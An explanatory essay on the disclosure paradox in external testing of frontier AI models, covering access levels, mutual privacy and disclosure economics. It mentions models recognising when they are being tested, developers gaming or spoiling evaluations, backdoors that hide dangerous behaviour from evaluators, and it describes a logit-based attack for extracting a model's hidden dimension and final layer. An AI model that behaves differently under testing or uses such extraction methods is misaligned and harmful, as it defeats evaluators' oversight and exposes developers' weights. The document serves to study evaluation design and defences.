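# The disclosure paradox in giving external evaluators access to frontier AI models

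## The paradox, and what each party has to lose

The disclosure paradox is a problem in the economics of information: buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, by which point they already have it. The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the standard version of the problem in 1962. It now arises when the companies that build the most capable AI models let outsiders test them for dangerous abilities, because the testing can reveal secrets on both sides.

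Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether competitive markets put the right amount of effort into invention. He treated invention as the production of information, and argued that information is hard to sell. Because it costs little to pass on, a single purchaser can reproduce it and break the original owner's monopoly. Information also has the problem that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has acquired it for nothing.

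A buyer who inspects a secret chemical formula has already received what the seller is offering. A car or a house can be inspected thoroughly and still belong to the seller afterward. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, a paper on negotiating over inventions inside secure hardware, remark that Pythagoras could not have explained his theorem to a listener and then told him to forget it if he didn't pay. Inventors and investors who foresee this problem both hold back. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the stalemate as "I won't tell you until you pay" against "I won't pay until I know".

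Arrow thought the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep secure property rights in the use of information, because buyers could then examine it freely and pay only for what they used. He doubted that any law could protect information so completely, because using it productively reveals part of it and staff take it with them when they change employers. Without such protection, he thought, a buyer may rely on what similar information has been worth in the past. People do something similar when they judge a new AI model by how its predecessors behaved. This is least reliable when the new model is far more capable than any before it, which is also when an accurate judgment matters most.

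Arrow cited Richard Nelson, who had taken a similar view of research and markets in his 1959 article "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research". The two men moved in the same circle at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) wrote that both had approached the subject largely in terms of "market failure". In the 1959 article, he also argued for doing basic research in universities and public laboratories, which are more willing than firms to publish their findings.

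### The parties and what they hold

The developer is a company that trains frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. The developer most closely guards the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model without the developer's permission.

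External evaluators are people or organisations outside an AI company who test its models or check its safety claims. Some are private, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which a 2026 Fortune article lists among the organisations that already have the expertise. Their main asset is their stock of tests. Others belong to governments. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, including unreleased ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government evaluators can also work in classified settings, with knowledge that private evaluators usually lack.

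Much of this work is pre-deployment testing, done before the public can use the model. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early model versions since the launch of GPT-4. Before release, a bad result can still stop or change the launch. The developer's secrets are also least exposed then, because no competitor has yet been able to study the model's answers.

How much an evaluator learns depends on the depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three depths, on which they build a scale of access levels:

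- Black-box access: the evaluator sends the model questions and reads what comes back, sometimes including the model's written reasoning.
- Grey-box access: the evaluator also gets some of the internals, for example the probability the model gave to each candidate for the next word, or the chance to train the model further on data of the evaluator's choosing.
- White-box access: the evaluator can view and change the model's internal states and retrain it towards any objective.

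A developer can give an evaluator white-box access without handing over a copy of the model. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works on them through an interface or on the company's premises. Black-box access also carries risks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use ordinary interface access to work out features of a model, extract pieces of its training data and train imitations on its answers.

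The depth of an evaluator's access is separate from whether the model's safeguards are on. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters on top, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs a version without these safeguards. NIST reports that developers frequently supply one. An evaluator who can only send prompts to such a version and read its answers may learn almost nothing about how it works, but still has a tool that an attacker would want.

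### An imagined case

Suppose a developer, Alder, has trained a model and plans to release it in three weeks. Alder's staff believe the model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. An outside evaluator, Wren, has a relevant, unpublished test. Specialists spent a year writing its 200 questions about the practical problems of growing and altering viruses.

Alder offers question-and-answer access to the release version, with its refusals intact, on Alder's servers. Wren asks for the version without safeguards, some of the model's internal values, and proof that Alder will keep no record of the questions. Alder hesitates over the first two requests because of what Wren might learn or leak. It has no obvious way to meet the third, since the questions have to pass through its machines.

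### Three forms of the paradox

**Developers cannot show that a model is safe without exposing it and their methods.** Say the release version scores badly on Wren's test. The model may lack the knowledge, it may be refusing to share it, or Wren may have asked poorly. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models have also begun to recognise when someone is testing them (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Questioning the model is not enough to separate these explanations well, because no evaluator can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce the number of false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that evaluators miss.

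A good score is also ambiguous. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. The drawing seemed impressive, but it looks less so to someone who knows that programmers have posted many TikZ animals online and that the training data may have included them. Evaluators could tell whether the model was reasoning or copying only by inspecting that data.

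The developer has a different reason to withhold each thing Wren might ask to see. Design and training methods are worth money. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Details of the safeguards would help people get around them, and training data may contain personal information.

Developers may also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. A company may keep its training data private to protect itself from copyright claims, or stay vague about versions to submit one model for testing and sell another. So a claim of confidentiality is weak evidence that disclosure would hurt anyone but the company. The vagueness about versions looks fixable, because a company could label each version with an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about the model.

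**The evaluator cannot show that a test is sound without exposing the test.** If the result is bad, Alder will want to know whether Wren's questions measure skill with viruses or textbook trivia, and whether the answer key is right. Showing Alder the questions is the convincing way to settle this, but Alder could then train its next model to fail those 200 questions without changing its other abilities. Alder could also spoil the test by accident, if the questions ended up in a training set. Either way, the test would no longer measure anything, whereas Alder could still use its own model after someone stole a copy.

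Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars recognised the official test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need detection software to cheat, because it usually knows which tests are under way and controls the system throughout. Test makers already take precautions against this kind of cheating. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from OpenAI's servers.

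There is a case against evaluators keeping so much secret. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that evaluators could get most of that benefit from deeper access to the model and better information about it. That is probably right, but the developer would then have to expose more so that the evaluator could keep its test private.

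**Neither party can prove to others that a model has a dangerous capability without revealing some dangerous information.** Suppose Alder gives way, and the version without safeguards answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly. Wren wants to warn the government and perhaps the public. The best evidence is the transcript, but it contains correct answers to hard questions about viruses, which could help someone cause harm. Charnock and colleagues note that detailed evaluation records might reveal information about specific pathogens or weak points in the safeguards. If Wren publishes only the score, Alder can dispute it and outsiders can't tell who is right. Alder would face the same problem if its own staff discovered the capability and wanted to warn a competitor.

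The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where the dangerous information has a market price. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder benchmark in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Running the benchmark through a developer's interface could reveal the flaws to the developer, and publishing it would let anyone else exploit them.

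The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that secret government evaluations give worried people no real assurance and let them suspect that a company won approval through political connections. It still accepts that public reports should leave out details useful for a cyberattack.

### Where the fit with Arrow is loose

Arrow's buyer wants to own the information. Wren has no use for Alder's model and wants only a true answer to a question about it, so they can't settle the matter by agreeing on a price. Arrow's seller also has a reason to risk some disclosure, because a buyer who sees nothing won't buy, whereas Alder can turn Wren away and still release the model where testing is voluntary. Chan's advice to evaluators, in Axios, was that "you have to stay on their good side". Bucknall and colleagues also describe evaluators' weak bargaining position, and add that a badly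 drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and leave the developer's model exposed.

Both parties have secrets here, while in Arrow's market only the seller does. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator may require from the owner. Let *P*<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and *R*<sub>M</sub> what the owner may require from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if either *P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> or *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> is non-empty, and it is mutual if both are. For Alder and Wren, the first overlap includes the version of the model without safeguards, and the second includes Wren's questions. Alder may not need to read the questions for their own sake, but it does want to check that Wren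 is staying within the agreed limits, and the natural way to check is to watch what Wren types.

The largest departure from Arrow concerns the public. Brundage and colleagues observe that people outside the companies are exposed to both the benefits and the risks of these systems but can scrutinise very little. Brundage and colleagues do not think publishing everything would help, because many of the details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Their model is the financial auditor, who reads private accounts and publishes a conclusion that strangers rely on. This gives the public some information, but the public faces its own paradox because it cannot check the auditor's conclusion without seeing what the auditor saw.

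Arrow's remedies also fit badly. Property rights might protect Alder's training methods from a competitor, but owning a recipe for a pathogen does not stop anyone else from following it. And Arrow thought that information, once it exists, should ideally be available free of charge to everyone who can use it, whereas the answers to Wren's questions should ideally reach as few people as possible.

One of these differences helps the parties. Arrow's buyer must eventually receive the information because he means to use it, but Wren, a regulator or an insurer needs only a reliable answer about it, which can disclose much less. For example, "The model scored below the danger line" reveals neither Alder's weights nor Wren's questions. However, it is hard to give people who have seen neither a good reason to believe that statement.

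## The economics of revealing a secret to someone who could misuse it

Economists have modelled how much of a secret a seller will reveal to a buyer who could take it without paying, and what outsiders should conclude when a firm stays silent about its product. Both kinds of model help explain why developers give evaluators access, and why they limit that access.

### Why the seller discloses nothing

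Stephenson and colleagues start from a market with no protection for secrets. A seller has a secret worth *w*, and only the seller knows how much that is. Working alone, the seller can realise just a fraction *a* of the value. The seller chooses an amount *d* to disclose, anywhere from nothing to all of *w*, and the buyer won't invest without seeing something. After the disclosure, the buyer has two options:

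- Pay a price *P*. The buyer ends up with *d* − *P*, and the seller with *P* + *a*(*w* − *d*).
- Take the disclosed part for free. The buyer ends up with *d*, and the seller with *a*(*w* − *d*).

At any positive price, the buyer does better by taking the secret than by paying for it. A seller who foresees this expects *a*(*w* − *d*), which shrinks as *d* grows, and so discloses nothing. The seller then gets *aw* and the buyer gets zero.

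Let *w* be 100 and *a* be 0.4. The seller gets 40 by staying silent, 20 by disclosing half the secret, and 0 by disclosing all of it. But the secret would be worth 100 with the buyer's investment, so silence wastes 60. At a price of 70, each party would be 30 better off than under silence. They can't make this deal because nothing would force the buyer to honor it after the disclosure. Stephenson and colleagues propose to solve this problem with secure hardware.

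The model assumes that the seller loses the whole value of whatever the buyer takes. This is harsh, since inventors can often keep using an idea that someone has copied. But the result holds as long as the seller loses something from theft, because each extra unit of disclosure then lowers the seller's payoff. There is also some empirical evidence of the effect. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which Dushnitsky and Shaver found that many relationships never formed, possibly because entrepreneurs feared imitation.

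Alder, the developer in the imagined case, stands to gain whatever a favourable report from Wren would bring, which might be easier sales or cheaper insurance, where a seller would receive a price. The seller's risk is theft, and Alder's is a leak, which a careless or hacked evaluator can cause with as much harm as a dishonest one. Alder is also worse placed than the seller in one respect, because a buyer can promise a price in advance, but an evaluator who promised a favourable report would be useless.

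### Older ways out

*Expropriation and inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) models an inventor who is selling an idea that the law does not protect and reveals everything to one buyer for free. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) later explained that the inventor's leverage is the power to tell the buyer's competitor as well.

Suppose an invention is worth 100 to a firm that has it alone, and 30 to each of two firms that share it. If the first firm takes the idea and pays nothing, the inventor can sell it to the second for up to 30. The first firm's profit would then fall from 100 to 30, so that firm does better to pay the inventor about 30 for silence and keep 70. The inventor's threat to go to the second firm is credible because the inventor would profit from the sale. Even an inventor with almost no money can earn a good share of the value this way.

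Anton and Yao call this the blackmail model. In AI testing, Alder can't discipline Wren by threatening to give Alder's methods to a competitor, since Alder would be the main victim. Once Wren had seen the methods, however, it could use the same threat to blackmail Alder.

Anton and Yao (2002), in *The Sale of Ideas*, considered a seller who gives away part of an idea and stakes money on the rest. They measured an idea by the chance of success it gives a firm developing a product. Two buyers compete, and each has a chance *α* of succeeding unaided. The seller's full idea would raise that chance to *θ*. A firm that succeeds alone earns *Π*, and the seller can stake an amount *L*, which is less than *αΠ*. In equilibrium the seller freely discloses enough to raise the buyers' chance to

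*r* = *L*/*Π* + (1 − *L*/(*αΠ*))*θ*

and the buyers bid for the remainder. The winning contract pays the seller well if the buyer profits and takes the stake if the buyer earns nothing. A seller with a weaker idea gains nothing by posing as a stronger one, because the stake would be lost more often.

Suppose *Π* = 100, *α* = 0.2 and *θ* = 0.6. A seller who can stake 10 gives away enough to bring the buyers to 0.4 and earns 20 from selling the rest. A seller who can stake only 5 has to bring them to 0.5 and earns 10. A seller with nothing to stake must give away the entire idea and earns nothing. Anton and Yao (2005) added that a seller with legal protection for one part of an invention should sell that part first, because the proceeds increase the stake available for the unprotected part.

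A developer could try something similar by showing some of its internal test records and agreeing to pay a large sum if the model later proved dangerous. The agreement to pay might be useful evidence, since a developer that trusted its own results would be more willing to offer it. But the harms that matter most are rare, slow to appear and hard to trace to one model, and the worst would far exceed any sum a company could post. The partial disclosure is even less effective. A seller can't reveal knowledge it doesn't have, so revealing part of a secret proves that the seller has at least that part. Alder instead wants to prove that its model *lacks* an ability, and fifty harmless answers can't prove this because a dangerous model can produce them as easily as a safe one.

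The usual legal answers are patents and non-disclosure agreements. In 1974 the US Supreme Court reasoned, in a passage that the law professor Camilla Hrdy quotes, that people would hoard their secrets if they could not bind others to protect them. Patents do little for Alder because a patent owner has to publish the invention. Competitors can then design around it, as *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points out. To enforce a patent on a training method, Alder would also have to prove that a competitor had used the method in a private training run. Anton and Yao (2004) explored why firms rely more on secrecy for more significant inventions.

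A non-disclosure agreement keeps the secret unpublished, but it is hard to enforce. Anton and Yao (2008) explain in *Attracting Skeptical Buyers* that a court must work out who knew what and when, and whether the recipient used it. Courts are also reluctant to impose very large penalties. Stephenson and colleagues add that the owner would in principle have to watch for every possible use of the information, and that aggressive enforcement would punish innocent people.

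Recipients also have reason to dislike confidentiality agreements, because a firm that agrees to keep an idea secret risks a lawsuit if it later develops something similar by itself. In a 1996 survey that Anton and Yao cite, nearly half of 243 corporations would not examine an unsolicited idea until the inventor waived confidentiality. Sellers with good ideas may waive it so that firms will consider their ideas, and sellers with poor ideas then do the same to avoid standing out.

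An evaluator that works for several developers has the same worry. If Wren sees how Alder trains its models and then helps one of Alder's competitors interpret a test, Alder may suspect that Wren passed something on. Wren will struggle to prove that it didn't, so it may prefer not to see the information at all. A small non-profit also couldn't pay damages anywhere near the value of a leading model's weights, so the agreement deters carelessness but wouldn't cover the developer's loss.

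The disclosure paradox also arises in law. Buccafusco (2025) observes that it is hard to know whether a trade secret deserves protection without first revealing it, citing fracking chemicals and the algorithms that courts use in bail and sentencing. A regulator who wanted to know whether Alder's secrecy was justified would need to see the information Alder was withholding.

### Reading silence as bad news

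If disclosure is so risky that a firm might refuse it, outsiders might try to learn from the refusal. Under the unravelling result, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached in separate 1981 papers, a seller that knows its product's quality and can prove it at no cost will always disclose it, because buyers assume the worst of any seller that doesn't.

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an observer will expect an average of 2.9 from the rest. Everyone above 2.9 then gains by revealing. Once they do, the observer expects an average of 2.45 from those still silent, so students above 2.45 reveal as well, and so on down to 2.0.

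If this held for AI, a developer that declined testing would look as bad as one with a terrible score. Even developers with mediocre models would hurry to have them tested without a law requiring it. But *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the result, and several fail in ordinary markets. Restaurants, for example, have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to.

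Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure is costly, only those with good enough news disclose. Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest, and each developer wants outsiders to believe its score is as high as possible. Suppose also that disclosing hurts a developer as much as losing *c* points. If everyone below a threshold *T* stays silent, outsiders will credit a silent developer with the average score of that group, *T*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*. If *c* is 20, developers scoring below 40 stay silent. If *c* is 30, the threshold rises to 60, and if *c* is 50 or more, nobody discloses.

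For Alder, the danger of giving access is mostly to its weights and methods. It might therefore refuse even if its model is fairly safe, and the more valuable its secrets are, the less outsiders can infer from the refusal. Every developer can cite this danger as a respectable excuse, including those with something to hide. Better tests would weaken the excuse. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises Verrecchia's later result that the disclosure threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a firm more damage.

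Ronald Dye found a different route to silence in 1985. Outsiders may not know whether the firm has any information to disclose. Using the same scores, with no cost of disclosure, let *p* be the chance that a developer has no result. A developer with a bad result can hide among those that haven't looked, whom outsiders credit with the average of 50. The threshold solves

*p*(*T* − 50) + (1 − *p*)*T*²/200 = 0.

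If *p* is 20%, developers with scores below about 31 keep quiet. If it is 50%, the threshold is about 41.

This excuse is weak for well-known dangers, such as help with biological weapons, because outsiders expect a frontier developer to have tested for them. It is much stronger for new or obscure ones. A public list of the tests a developer had run, even without scores, would shrink *p*. But forcing developers to publish the scores could backfire. Dranove and Jin describe models in which firms that must disclose whatever they find investigate less, as a drug company might cut back its studies of side effects.

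Of the assumptions behind unravelling, the one that fits AI worst is that customers will pay for better quality and punish silence. A company buying a coding assistant cares whether the code works. It has little reason to pay more because the model is less useful to a terrorist, since almost all of that benefit goes to other people. Developers may also share an interest in silence. Dranove and Jin say that all cigarette manufacturers, even those with less harmful products, were reluctant to disclose long-term harms because the news would have hurt demand for every brand.

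Even if every evaluator is honest, published results can mislead when developers choose which ones to show. Dranove and Jin cite work by Skreta and Veldkamp on credit ratings, in which each agency's estimate is unbiased but the published ratings are too favourable, because issuers shop around and disclose selectively. A developer that hired three evaluators and published only the most favourable result would create the same bias.

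### How deep will voluntary access go?

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these incentives affect the depth of access. Let *B* be the developer's gain from the assurance that testing provides, *p* the chance of a leak, and *V* the value of the secret to the developer. Only *B* and *p* depend on the depth of access. The developer picks the depth that maximizes *B* − *pV*.

The public also gains *G* from assurance and would lose *H* from a leak, because thieves could misuse the model. The developer ignores both *G* and *H*. The best depth for the developer and the public together maximizes *B* + *G* − *p*(*V* + *H*).

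Let *V* and *H* each be $5 billion. The other amounts, in millions of dollars, are:

| Depth of access | Chance of a leak | Developer's gain (*B*) | Developer's net | Public's gain (*G*) | Public's net | Combined net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.1% | 20 | 15 | 40 | 35 | 50 |
| Grey-box | 0.5% | 35 | 10 | 100 | 75 | 85 |
| White-box | 2% | 45 | −55 | 180 | 80 | 25 |

The developer offers black-box access, the public would narrowly prefer white-box access, and grey-box access gives the two the highest combined payoff. Voluntary access is too shallow here because moving from black-box to grey-box access lowers the developer's payoff by 5 but raises the public's by 40.

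Several changes would close the gap. A payment of a little over $5 million would persuade the developer to offer grey-box access. The developer would also offer it if liability or conscience led it to count more than an eighth of the public's net gain as its own. If the chance of a leak under white-box access fell from 2% to below 0.6%, the developer would choose white-box access on its own. But if the secret were five times as valuable and nothing else changed, the developer would refuse even black-box testing. This is worrying because the most capable models are probably also the most valuable.

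The public doesn't always want deeper access. If a leak would cost it $20 billion instead of $5 billion, its net gain would be 20 with black-box access, 0 with grey-box and −220 with white-box, so it would prefer black-box access, as the developer does. Much of the argument for deep access therefore depends on how likely leaks are, which nobody can reliably estimate in practice. *B* is uncertain too. A developer that privately expects a bad result has less to gain from testing and may offer less access than the table suggests.

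### How far Arrow's argument reaches

Some legal scholars think economists and lawyers have given Arrow's argument too much weight. Oskar Liivak of Cornell Law School described Arrow's article as a pillar of the theory that inventors need patents as an incentive, because readers take it to rule out a purely market-based solution. Burstein (2012) argues in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* that robust markets for information can exist without intellectual property.

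His main point is that a secret can usually be divided into parts. In a passage that Techdirt's *Research Shows* (2012) quotes, he calls information "complex and multifaceted" and says its holders can manage which parts they reveal. They can also rely on contracts and industry norms. His practical examples are drug and biotechnology companies, which disclose in stages and build trust as they go, according to Technology Liberation Front's (2012) summary of an interview with him.

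This argument fits AI models better than most inventions. A developer can sell a model's answers to millions of people while keeping the weights to itself, so it can also let an evaluator see the answers. Many risks are visible in those answers. An evaluator can test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or writes convincing phishing emails for anyone who asks by sending it the requests a user would. A harmful answer proves the danger, and the evaluator doesn't need access to the weights to get it.

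Outputs are weaker evidence that a danger is absent, as with a good score on Wren's test, and they reveal little about what a thief could do by retraining a stolen copy. The disclosure paradox is therefore mild when an evaluator seeks proof of a common harm, but severe when a developer wants credit for the absence of a rare one. Most of what people want to know about catastrophic risks falls into the second case.

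Repeated dealings are another reason to doubt the bleak result of the baseline model, in which the parties meet only once. Stephenson and colleagues leave repetition and reputation to future work, but a simple calculation illustrates the effect. With the secret worth 100 and the price of 70, a buyer gains 100 by stealing and 30 by paying. If the seller offers a new secret on the same terms every year and never deals with a thief again, paying is better for any buyer who values next year's gains at more than 70% of this year's.

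An evaluator whose business depends on developers' trust has a similar reason to be careful, and it also has less use for the secret. Anton and Yao suggested in 2005 that intermediaries such as venture capitalists can judge an idea's value while having less incentive to steal it than a direct buyer would. These incentives seem the best reason for optimism about outside testing, but they don't protect a developer from an evaluator with poor computer security. And the evaluator risks losing developers' trust only if they can notice a leak and trace it to the right source.

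Reputation can also encourage an evaluator to be lenient. Dranove and Jin describe research on garages that inspect cars' exhaust emissions, which attract more customers if they are known for passing cars easily. They also cite a model of credit rating agencies in which reputation keeps the agencies honest only if a large share of their income comes from rating simple assets. Developers likewise choose their evaluators in voluntary testing, and frontier models are complex. Years of working together may convince Alder that Wren will keep its secrets, but also give the public more reason to wonder whether Wren would report bad news.

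## Graded access through an interface

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) named the practice of letting outsiders use a model through an interface while the developer keeps the weights. He observed that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and share and a tool that people can use without seeing the file. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information they would need to rebuild it.

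Access through an interface helps with the disclosure paradox because a developer can close an account but can't recall a file. Shevlane doubted that releasing only some of a model's files would work. Researchers at Microsoft tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the code that produces its text. Users who found substitute code online had full use of the model, and the rest couldn't use it at all.

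If Alder closes Wren's account, the testing stops, but Wren still knows whatever it learned from the model's answers.

### Why black-box access came to seem too little

Shevlane's controls restrict who may use a model and for what purpose, and stop users from altering or reproducing it. These limits suit customers, but evaluators often need to alter a model to find out what it can do. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) therefore asked how much access different kinds of safety research need. They reviewed published papers, interviewed researchers, and sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning it (training it further), inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background information such as the training data.

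Bucknall and Trager found that sampling was enough for many evaluations at the time, because most of these only measured behaviour. The researchers they interviewed thought future evaluations would have to go beyond behaviour. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build special research interfaces with fine-tuning, more detailed outputs and stable model versions. Stable versions matter because nobody can repeat a test on a model that the developer has replaced.

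Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) take a firmer position in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They point out that it is hard to prove a danger absent by asking a model questions, and that black-box testing hides which part of a system produced a result, so an evaluator can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one behind a good filter.

They give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the internals, the auditor can check whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If the auditor's classifiers can't predict from the model's internal states whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to match. This is better evidence than many conversations without pandering,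 though the auditor might have missed a representation that a better classifier would find.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same method works on any kind of model, and the risks are lower than with deeper access. This position disagrees less than it seems to with calls for deeper access, since a minimum doesn't rule out giving evaluators more.

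Casper and colleagues also set out how developers could give deep access safely. Under what they call "de facto white-box" access, evaluators run any analysis they like through an interface that prevents them from copying the model's parameters. In a related proposal, evaluators get complete access to a mock model, write their tests on it, and submit them for the developer to run on the real one. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level companies already accept. They add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff.

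### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned these ideas into a scale in January 2026, partly to clarify what "appropriate" means in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They grade three things separately: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has. They combine the grades into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

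| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Questions and answers, including with safeguards removed; the model's written reasoning; unfinished versions from training | Fine-tuning on any data; the probabilities of output words; control over how the model picks words; the safety filters' responses | All internal states and training signals; fine-tuning towards any objective; the filters themselves |
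| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; the design and performance of safeguards; assertions about in-house tests | Settings used in deployment; the methods of in-house tests | The make-up of the training data; full in-house reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

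At AL1, the developer keeps its architecture and most of its training recipe secret, but it gives the evaluator a working version of the model without refusals and a description of its safeguards that could help someone get around them. In return, the evaluator can offer only basic assurance. A clean result may mean only that the evaluator wrote weak prompts, or that the dangerous behaviour appears only in response to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that the evaluator would have to guess.

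Evaluators at AL2 depend less on finding the right prompt, because they can fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. They can also run the model under different settings and test its safeguards more precisely. But the developer now risks revealing details of the architecture. The evaluator also accumulates training data and methods that reliably bring out the model's worst behaviour, and these need to be kept secret too. AL2 doesn't give access to the model's internal states, so an evaluator may recover a hidden ability without learning how or why it was hidden.

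AL3 exposes nearly everything except the model file. Competitors could copy the methods for selecting training data, and a skilled evaluator could use the internal states and training signals to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues expect this level to give the most accurate results. The remaining errors come mostly from the fact that the science is immature. Researchers can find some concepts inside a model, but they can't yet list everything it knows.

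Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the result. This is somewhat circular, because the developer has to know roughly how dangerous a model is before choosing the level of access, and the evaluation is supposed to find that out. Starting every major new model at AL2 would avoid the worst of this problem, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risks.

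The scale handles time less well. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum of 20 business days, yet Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators at AL1 have too little time to design their own tests and that those at AL2 have more. Their account of how time interacts with the other two dimensions is more convincing. Detailed documents are of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them, while richer outputs can partly make up for limited time because evaluators then need fewer samples.

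### How an interface leaks

Word probabilities are one of the more useful things an evaluator gets at AL2. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and would need to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it. With probabilities for every word, the evaluator can calculate how likely that exact answer is without waiting for it to appear.

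The same numbers can reveal information that the developer keeps secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used them to work out a model's hidden dimension, which companies such as OpenAI and Google had declined to publish. The hidden dimension is the width of the model's internal representation, and it often correlates with the model's total size.

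At each step, a language model multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a fixed table of weights, *W*. This produces a much longer list of *l* scores, one for every word or word fragment the model could produce next. For Meta's LLaMA models, *h* is between 4,096 and 8,192, and *l* is 32,000. Because *W* is fixed, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns.

If *h* were 2, the scores for two different prompts would normally be enough to pin down both ingredients, and every later list would be a combination of the first two. An outsider can put the lists together in a matrix *Q* and count how many of them are independent. With enough varied prompts,

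rank(*Q*) = *h*.

When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, no matter how many more prompts they sent. Commercial interfaces didn't return full lists of scores, but some gave the probabilities of the most likely words and let users adjust the scores of chosen words. Together, these features gave enough information to reconstruct the lists.

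With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tested five of its models. Finding the hidden dimension cost $1 for ada (where it is 1,024) and $2 for babbage (2,048). For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the answers were right and asked the team not to publish the GPT-3.5 dimensions. The team also recovered the whole final layer of ada for $4 and babbage for $12, apart from an unknown linear transformation. They estimated that doing the same for the GPT-3.5 models would cost $2,000 to $8,000, but they didn't try because they wanted to protect the weights.

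OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer and no obvious way to extend the method to deeper layers. Still, it is worrying that two ordinary features, added for customers' convenience, exposed something the companies meant to keep secret.

Developers can prevent this without removing probabilities from evaluators' interfaces. The attack costs about a tenth as much for someone who can see probabilities and adjust scores, so a developer could let evaluators see probabilities but not adjust scores. It could also monitor the number of requests. The attack took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model, whereas asking each of Wren's 200 questions 100 times would take 20,000. Alder could count these requests without reading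 them, so Wren's test would stay private.

It is harder to say in advance which internal values are safe to share. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little of importance, while some quantities calculated from the weights might let an outsider reconstruct the weights themselves. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone else decide. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contains a matrix of access and risk for similar decisions.

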